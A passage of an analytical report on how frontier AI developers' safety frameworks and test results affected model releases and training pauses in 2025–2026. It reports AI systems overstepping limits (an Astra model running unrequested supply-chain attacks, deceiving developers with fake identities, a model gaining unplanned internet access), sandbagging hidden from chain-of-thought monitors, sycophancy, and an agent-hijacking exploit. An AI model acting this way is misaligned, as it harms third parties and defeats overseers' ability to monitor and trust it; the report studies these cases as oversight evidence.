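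It did so on 26 May. Under the text in force since July, a model has to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which is much harder than giving significant help, but the weapons need only be comparable to COVID-19 in their effects, which is a lower bar. A company that rewrites a threshold once its models have arguably reached it can't expect outsiders to treat the next one as fixed, even though the new definition may well describe the danger better.

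Anthropic is fairly open about its remaining discretion. It says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Test results therefore inform Anthropic's decisions, but it settles less beforehand than OpenAI does.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

All three companies take their rivals' actions into account. Anthropic has made additional commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind as expecting its framework to protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

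OpenAI allows itself to require weaker safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. However, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the duty to announce an adjustment doesn't clearly cover this.

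Such reasoning can remove a test's influence. In the earlier example, a flag raised the probability of danger to 31%, and a developer whose c/L was 5% held back every flagged model. Suppose rivals will soon release similar models that would do nine-tenths of the same damage anyway. Holding back would then prevent only a tenth of the loss, so the developer's c/L rises to 50%. Since that is above 31%, the developer should now release its models whether or not the test flags them.

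This reasoning holds if the developer is right about its rivals, but every rival can reason the same way. Each company might release a dangerous model because it expects the others to, even though all of them would have preferred to wait. For this reason, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer slows such a decline but doesn't prevent it, since a company can keep that promise while weakening its own safeguards, as long as the other developer's are weaker still.

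Developers can also be wrong about their rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, Anthropic maintained that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI's main pause in training lasted only two weeks, too short to refute Anthropic's general argument, but it shows that a competitor won't always race ahead and that the company with the softer written rule on competitors can't assume it will.

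### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI published the most detailed assessment of these policies in December 2025. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

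Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for a policy it has since replaced. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Most companies also hedged their most important actions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who would make the final decision.

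Stelling and colleagues conclude that these policies make it hard to predict what a company will decide, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. They think the policies work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold a company to account.

The absolute scores deserve some caution. The criteria come from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the assessment, and a company that shares SaferAI's aims but not its method would lose marks. The scores also cover only what companies have written down, so a careless company with a long policy might outscore a careful one with a short policy.

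Comparing the companies with one another avoids part of this problem, because a developer can't easily argue that a commitment is premature when a competitor has already published it. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the highest-scoring existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices scored 75% and the median was 20%. Companies could close much of that gap without any scientific progress, by appointing a risk officer or saying who can veto a release. In risk analysis, the combined best practices scored only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. Any formula linking test results to decisions would have to rely on risk analysis.

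### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Two models released in April 2026 show that a similar level of ability can cross a threshold in one developer's framework but not in another's. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in cyber and applied safeguards under its framework. Claude Mythos Preview had similar or greater ability, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. In an earlier version, Anthropic had named cyber attacks as a possible serious risk but put off setting a threshold, and it left the category out of version 3.0.

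The main evidence comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anterola and colleagues collected these results, all from runs with a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). The 95% intervals are exact and calculated from the counts.

| Model | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed | 95% interval | Developer's cyber rating |
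|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | About 11 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% | High |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% | No threshold |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% | High |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% | No threshold |

AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues took their figure of 6 from a later evaluation, but the average of 22 steps probably belongs to the earlier one. If six attempts had completed all 32 steps and the overall average was 22, the other four would have averaged only 7 steps, well below what much weaker models managed. With three completed attacks, the other seven attempts would have averaged about 18 steps, which is far more plausible.

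Anterola and colleagues write that Mythos Preview substantially exceeded GPT-5.5 on this test, but the samples are too small to establish that. If the two models had the same true success rate, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 would still occur about one time in six. A split of 3 to 2 would be almost no evidence of a difference. Other results suggest that Mythos Preview is more capable, including its 73% score on expert-level hacking exercises and its discovery of a real software vulnerability. Comparing the two frameworks requires only that Mythos Preview was at least roughly as capable as GPT-5.5.

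OpenAI's threshold may have influenced the safeguards on GPT-5.5, but the model's two completed attacks probably didn't. As the first row of the table shows, OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, although that model never completed the attack and averaged only half as many steps as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 would almost certainly have received the same rating if it had completed none. This casts doubt on the view of Anterola and colleagues that the threshold worked as intended because OpenAI had set a condition, the result clearly met it, and safeguards followed.

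Anthropic had no cyber threshold, but it still limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. It could have released the model more widely without breaking any cyber rule of its own, whereas OpenAI had told the public beforehand what a High rating would require.

To close such gaps, Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum under which developers would apply stronger safeguards to any model that completes the simulated attack at a fixed budget. The kind of safeguard would depend on who gets access. In their illustrative model, open access to a system like Mythos Preview adds about $68 billion a year in expected cyber harm. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the level under public release. These figures are rough because the inputs are mostly the researchers' own assumptions, but they show why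 a threshold based on ability alone can't determine how a developer should release a model.

The trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose would be close to a formula link, and both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have set it off. To prevent a single lucky run from deciding the matter, they would act only when the lower end of the exact confidence interval is above zero. But the lower end of that kind of interval is above zero as soon as a model succeeds once, so a single lucky run would still set off the trigger. The trigger is also likely to miss a capable model when testers make few attempts. A model that could complete the attack 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time.

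## What developers did with test results before releasing models

Since early 2025, developers have responded to test results by adding safeguards, restricting access, postponing launches and, in one known case, abandoning a finished model. They have also released models that their own testers had doubts about. The table lists the main decisions, what else could explain each one, and whether the test result was public at the time.

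| Date | Model | Result or evidence | Public before the decision? | What the developer did | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's own safety tests | No, model card came three weeks after release | Released | A worse result might still have stopped it |
| April 2025 | GPT-4o update | Some testers felt its behaviour was off | No | Released, then began withdrawing it three days later | Users' complaints prompted the withdrawal |
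| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Danger in biology not ruled out | No | Added ASL-3 safeguards, with no known delay | Safeguards were ready and might have been used anyway |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model | Safety tests unfinished | No | Delayed about three weeks | Quality, and a strong rival model |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI's own safety tests | No, model card came six weeks after release | Released | A worse result might still have stopped it |
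| February to June 2026 | Claude Mythos models | Strong hacking ability | No | Restricted to selected partners, about four months | High cost of running the model |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Not established | Not established | Deployment paused for at least a week | Not established |
| August to September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical cyber ability, first suspected and then confirmed | In part, from 7 August | Delayed several weeks, added safeguards, restricted cyber features | The Hugging Face breach |
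| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning harder to monitor | No | Released | Other tests of its behaviour had improved |
| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Fell short on staying within its authorised scope | No | Cancelled, successor out nearly two months later | Recent incidents and political pressure |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High rating for AI self-improvement | No | Released with more monitoring and stricter filters | Its cyber rating already called for both |
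| Disclosed 30 November 2026 | New Anthropic models | Misuse classifiers below standard | No | Paused general release, no end date | Anthropic was campaigning for new laws |

Almost four weeks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told the public that the model might have reached its Critical threshold. Except for Astra and Fable 5, the public could not read a model's test results until after the company had decided to release it. Any influence the results had on those launches was therefore mostly private.

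### Safeguards added at launch

Claude Opus 4, the first model to receive Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, is the clearest case of a test result changing the terms of a release. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* relays chief scientist Jared Kaplan's explanation that someone could try to make a virus like COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". If the tests had ruled this out, Anthropic's policy would not have required ASL-3. The company might have applied it anyway, since it had the safeguards ready by launch day and must have started building them well before the final tests.

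In September 2023, Anthropic promised that by the time it reached ASL-3 it would define the next level, ASL-4, and describe the tests that would give early warning of it. The policy in force when Opus 4 came out had thresholds for ASL-4 but not those detailed tests. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 text was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. That revision came long before the Opus 4 results, so Anthropic didn't drop the promise in response to them. The results led Anthropic to switch on protections it already had, but not to delay the release until it had described the ASL-4 tests.

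OpenAI also added safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model with a High rating for AI self-improvement. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) attributes the wider monitoring and stricter filters to the model's risk ratings. But those ratings included a Critical rating for cyber, which alone called for strong protections, so the self-improvement result may have made no difference.

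### Delays with more than one cause

On 11 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indefinitely postponed the release of the company's open-weight model, which had been planned for the following week. He said that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the developer can't withdraw it after release.

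OpenAI released the model, called gpt-oss, on 5 August after extra tests in which it fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version fell short of its High threshold, so the release went ahead. If a bad result would have stopped the release, then the good result influenced it, but we don't know what OpenAI would have done after a bad result.

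Safety may not have been the only reason for waiting. Aidan Clark, who led the work on the model, said OpenAI wanted to be proud of it "along every axis", which covers quality as well as safety. On the day of Altman's announcement, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding benchmarks. Altman had also postponed the model in June, mentioning an unexpected research advance but no danger.

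According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company first had its Mythos models in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger cyber safeguards. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote.

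Cost could also explain the delay. The forum post *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* quotes Anthropic as saying in the spring that the model was "very expensive" to serve and that it was working on efficiency "before any general release". Safety also can't account for the full four months, because every model needs some time between the end of training and its launch. And Anthropic had no cyber threshold that required it to wait.

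OpenAI's refusal in 2019 to release GPT-2, a text generator it called too dangerous, is another reason for doubt. Bau (2026) compares it with Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos, and recalls wondering at the time whether withholding GPT-2 meant much. The case for caution was stronger with Mythos, which had completed simulated attacks on a whole network. Cost alone also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic picked cyber defenders as its first users, when it could have charged anyone a high price. The hacking results probably explain who got access, and cost probably explains some of the wait.

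GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case. After its "cannot rule out" announcement of 7 August, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected web browser and took full control of an operating system.

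OpenAI at first gave the full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. The Next Web (2026) reported that the version released on 3 September refused to write even demonstration attacks, and that business customers had no access until an administrator turned it on. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol, in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking.

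The breach would have delayed Astra even if the model had scored badly at hacking. A spokesperson quoted by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, said the release had slipped by some weeks "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI then took extra time to make the model safe. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that, earlier in the week of the August announcement, OpenAI staff told a security conference they were already slowing research to improve security.

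The limits on cyber features are better evidence that the test results influenced the release. A company worried only about another breach of its test systems would have had reason to isolate them, but much less reason to stop customers from writing attacks. If the model had done worse on the hacking tests, the release would probably have been more open, but perhaps only slightly earlier.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

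OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a test result can stop a launch. The model was due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. On 28 September Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in a statement carried by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation and on how it told users what kind of work it had done.

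Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models. Customers might well have preferred it for that reason, so OpenAI gave up something of commercial value.

AFP reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release (*OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns*, 2026), while Beaumont reported a delay (*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). OpenAI skipped the model and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, nearly two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). It did sell GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model of the same generation, which suggests that it objected specifically to the skipped Astra model.

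OpenAI was already under pressure when it made the decision. It had paused training the week before, it apologised to Australia that day over its agents' access to government websites, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Another incident would now do OpenAI more harm, which raised L in the earlier calculation, so a result that it might have accepted in June could justify holding the model in September. The cost of holding it, c, was also fairly low because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. The test result was probably necessary for the cancellation, but it may not have been enough without the pressure.

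Jain's statement included neither a score nor a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how far below the pass mark the model scored or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed.

### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" to improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying "they were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, a rare public example of a company restricting internal deployment.

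Johnson's headline merges the release pause with a six-week delay in training the next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports them separately. Amodei called the training delay a proactive step, but he linked the release pause to a finding that the classifiers weren't good enough. If that account is right, the finding influenced when the models were released, and better classifiers would have led to earlier launches.

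Amodei's statement is hard to check because it names no models and gives no scores, and the pause has no fixed end. He made it in an essay calling for laws that would let regulators stop the training or deployment of models that fail safety requirements, and he presented Anthropic's conduct as an example for the industry. Because he was advocating rules that would also bind Anthropic's rivals, the company had a reason to show that it already followed them.

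On the other hand, the pause was expensive for Anthropic. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost that mostly collects criticism of Amodei's proposals. Anthropic could have made the same political argument without holding back products while a competitor released its own, so the stated reason for the pause is fairly credible.

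### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #172* that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with strong safeguards, to the public in June 2026. Its deployment stopped soon afterwards. On the seventh day of the pause, Zvi estimated in *AI #173* that the chance the pause would end by 1 July was slightly under 50%.

He also argued that no classifier on the model could separate attack from defence as finely as the critics demanded. In his view, if a classifier let harmless coding requests through, people could get around it with similar requests, and the only other remedy was to remove most of the model's ability to code.

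Judging by his objection, the dispute seems to have been about people evading the cyber safeguards. It is unclear who ordered the suspension, or whether they relied on a test, a real attack or something else. Until that is known, the case isn't evidence for or against the influence of test results. If a government stopped the model, for example, the case would be evidence about public authority rather than how Anthropic treats its own findings.

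### Releases that went ahead despite doubts

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. In a review published a week later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company admitted that before the release some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, and it released the update because its other evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, after users complained in public.

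The testers had found the fault but reported it as an impression, and OpenAI gave more weight to numbers that measured other things. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative. Its handling of GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later is at least consistent with that promise.

Some companies have released a model before reporting on its safety. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, a short equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that it regarded the release as experimental and had already tested the model for safety. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card six weeks later. Readers had no chance to object before these launches, and a company that sets its own date for reporting has less reason to worry about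 their reaction. A late report doesn't mean that the company skipped the tests or would have ignored a bad result.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite a more specific warning. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and other programs check it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI reported on launch day that these checks had become less reliable, because Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating.

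OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on purpose on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and that both lowered their scores from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI then told them to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly.

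The UK's AISI reached a similar view from different evidence. It found that without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve only those that take a person 3.6 minutes. Monitors have less to read when a model can do this much work this way. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, and it did not have time to test whether the model could evade monitors in longer tasks.

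OpenAI had arguments for releasing Astra anyway. The model had hidden its misconduct mainly when told to, and it broke rules less often than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests. When OpenAI instructed it to attack a forbidden target, a monitor that could see both its actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. According to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said it would not tolerate any further decline without new ways to check that its models behave.

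Even so, the finding weakens the evidence behind other parts of the decision. OpenAI kept Astra below the Critical level in biology because the model scored under the threshold on four tests, but deliberate underperformance would also produce low scores. There is no sign that Astra did this unprompted. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for how easily a model can be monitored, so a bad result on that measure did not require the company to act. The promise about further decline includes no number, so OpenAI will again have to judge when the limit has been reached.

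### AISI's finding on unrequested attacks

Before Astra's release, AISI had also tested how the model behaved in a simulated security exercise. It was supposed to attack only certain systems. In 29.2% of runs, it carried out a complete supply-chain attack on software outside the exercise, meaning it planted malicious code in a program that other people rely on. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI had tested on a smaller set of tasks.

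Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra created fake identities to deceive open-source developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked other systems. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of bounds and then did it anyway.

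All of this happened in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. AISI considered the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently. The figures show that the model's own training wouldn't reliably prevent an attack if the outer protections failed, but under these conditions they don't estimate how often a customer's copy of Astra would attack someone.

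Real failures of this kind had also occurred with other models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network during an earlier AISI exercise with live internet access. AISI thought the instructions may have contributed because they hadn't explained how agents could use the internet. In October, AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

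In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra behaved better than Sol. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach and added tempting targets that the models had no permission to touch. Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical forum post, argues that OpenAI trained away the failures it knew about and left the underlying problem. It cites the much smaller improvement in realistic work as evidence. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

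That explanation is plausible, but the post overstates how hard the pattern is to explain in other ways. AISI's headline figure counts completed attacks, so a more capable model could score higher even if it was no more willing to attack. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had worked out that no person had answered. A human supervisor who said no might have stopped some of the attacks.

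### Whether publication changed anything

AISI published its own, more detailed account of these tests on 28 September. OpenAI had the findings before it released the model, and critics were quoting them in early September.

OpenAI didn't visibly restrict GPT-6 Astra in response. The day after AISI's post, it added a section to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model, so if anything it was putting the model to wider use. The system card's change log up to that date lists corrections, clarifications and new products, but no new limits.

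OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra on the same day that AISI published its findings of similar faults in an older model. OpenAI attributed the decision to its own tests of Astra, which it must have run before AISI's post appeared. AISI's earlier private report may have led OpenAI to check more carefully whether its models stay within scope, but that would be an influence of the result rather than of its publication.

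Criticism may have led OpenAI to describe Astra more honestly, though the product stayed the same. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how its test with planted targets related to Astra's training. It added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The revisions addressed much the same points that Socket and the forum post had raised, although OpenAI didn't say it was responding to anyone.

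Private reports from outsiders have a better record. In July 2025 a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The team combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and could then take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws after CAISI reported them, and described the work two months later in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Publishing the flaws before they were fixed would have helped attackers. The case was also easy for OpenAI because it could repair the product without withdrawing it.

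AISI published another result in December. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to get through. GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 attempts, and a typical run took about 15 hours and $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra, on sale since September, succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error had given the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended.

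GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks by then. OpenAI replied that the public version had stricter limits and that customers needed separate approval for its cyber features, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays The Guardian's report. This was a reasonable answer, because OpenAI had already rated the model Critical for cyber and learned little from another demonstration of its hacking ability. To change the decision, AISI would have needed to show that the public safeguards didn't work.

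The result was more useful to organisations that might be attacked. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, retire outdated ones and treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. If organisations follow this advice, publishing the result will have reduced the danger without affecting the release.

The table includes no case in which a developer delayed or withdrew a model because of a safety evaluation published by an outsider. The GPT-4o update comes closest. Users posted examples of its flattery, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. But these were complaints about a product already in use, and OpenAI could easily go back to the previous version.

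### Which decisions become public

The public knows about these decisions mainly because companies chose to describe them or journalists found out. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Another unreleased OpenAI model played a key part in the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI has since deactivated the model, according to Forlini. The company hasn't named it, and outsiders might never have learned of it without the breach.

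Developers also selectively disclose incidents that could affect a release. In September 2026, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal inquired, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. For about four months, people choosing whether to use Gemini didn't know about the hacks.

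Test results could look less influential than they are if developers cancel models without disclosing it. A developer that finds a serious problem early and drops the model has no launch to postpone and no system card to publish, so the public record may omit the cases where testing had the most effect.

Selective disclosure can also exaggerate the share of shelved models that were held back for safety reasons. Suppose a company shelves ten finished models, three because they are dangerous and seven because they are too expensive or not good enough. It discloses two of the dangerous ones, because caution is good for its reputation, and one of the others. Outsiders who see only those three conclude that two-thirds of the shelved models failed on safety, when the true share was 30%.

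Companies also choose which cause of a delay to mention. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI's spokesperson first said that the Hugging Face breach had delayed it. After the launch, Altman told Fox Business that OpenAI had "set a new standard" with the model and that this was "why it took us a while to get it out" (*OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*). Both statements may be true, but Altman presented a delay partly caused by a security failure as evidence of high standards.

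Amodei described the Mythos delay in October, in a reply to an advocate who had criticised Anthropic's response to a leaked AI safety bill. The delay was one of nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. Outsiders can confirm that only selected partners had Mythos in the spring, but they have only his word that Anthropic had such models in February and would have released them sooner if they had been worse at hacking.

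The table has the same weakness, because it lists decisions that attracted attention. It leaves out many routine launches where the tests found nothing unusual, and it mostly covers OpenAI and Anthropic, which have written the most about their own restraint. The share of delays in the table therefore doesn't show how often a bad result stops a release. To work that out, outsiders would need a list of every model each developer finished testing, including unreleased ones, with the results and the reasons for each decision.

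## Computing power, training runs and staff inside AI companies

A developer releases a major model a few times a year but constantly divides chips and staff between projects, usually without telling outsiders. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training, moved resources towards safety and publicly explained why. Going by their explanations, test scores prompted few of these decisions, fewer than incidents did.

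### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to the promised amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

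OpenAI had not tied the pledge to any test, so no result could raise or lower the amount. The size of the pledge was also open to dispute, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, rather than of whatever it acquired later, and had no yearly schedule. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled every year, the whole pledge would have equalled only 2.5% of its capacity by July 2026, and OpenAI could have kept its word while using nearly all of its computing power to make models more capable.

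The reporting relied mostly on unnamed people, but Leike's public complaint supports it, and OpenAI has not published accounts that would settle the matter. A promise of a fixed share of computing power is hard to enforce when only the company can see how its chips are used.

### What companies disclose now

No large developer is known to regularly publish the share of its total computing power that goes to safety. The closest figure is the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring, which is about 20% of the inference compute being monitored, not of the company's total. Inference means running a trained model rather than training it.

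This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. If the monitored work took up a quarter of OpenAI's capacity, monitoring it would use another 5%. The estimate leaves out alignment research and safety testing, and OpenAI says the share varies substantially between workloads. The capacity is used to run detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power.

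A test result influenced part of this spending. OpenAI required the monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. (Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the developer's software rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks.) After its August finding about Astra's cyber ability, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. If it had estimated Astra's ability to be lower, it would presumably have left that computing power free for other work, at least for a while. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment of its frontier models that used tools, so it might soon have adopted much the same rule without the finding.

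Anthropic has disclosed staff numbers instead. These are hard to interpret without knowing how many people already worked on safety or how many new employees joined the product teams in the meantime.

### What prompted the decisions of 2026

The last column of the table gives the most likely trigger for each decision.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Decision | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security | Not established, possibly tests of hacking ability |
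| Disclosed 18 August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks | Mainly an incident |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | An incident and early test results |
| Disclosed 31 August | Anthropic | Paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Probably incidents |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Stopped training its most capable models | An incident |
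| November to January | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining its next model and moved over 100 more staff | General caution |

OpenAI attributed its August slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and the preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking ability. The breach probably accounts for the two-week pause. Immediately after it, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then cleared the workloads to resume one by one. The new monitoring rules also covered models as capable as Sol, which was weaker than Astra, so OpenAI would have needed most of these changes even if Astra had scored badly.

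The test results probably mattered more for the large run, which was meant for future versions of Astra. OpenAI said in August that it would first use smaller runs and evaluations to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. On 1 September it reported that the large run had restarted four days earlier, once the new safety and security requirements were in place, but that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. It didn't say which evaluation results had satisfied it or what result would have kept the run on hold.

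OpenAI described the security work as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research". The blogger thezvi gave the company some credit but doubted that the pause was much of a sacrifice. He argued that a company has to start by doing the right thing when that is easy, or when the alternative would be worse for the company, and that this pause did not commit OpenAI to any longer pause. His doubt is reasonable, because a company whose agents have just broken into another business has strong legal and commercial reasons to repair its systems before running them again.

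Safety research may have made up a larger share of the work that continued during the pause, because OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the new, secure environments first, while many other workloads had to wait.

OpenAI began an 11-day pause in September after a research model gained unplanned access to the internet. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

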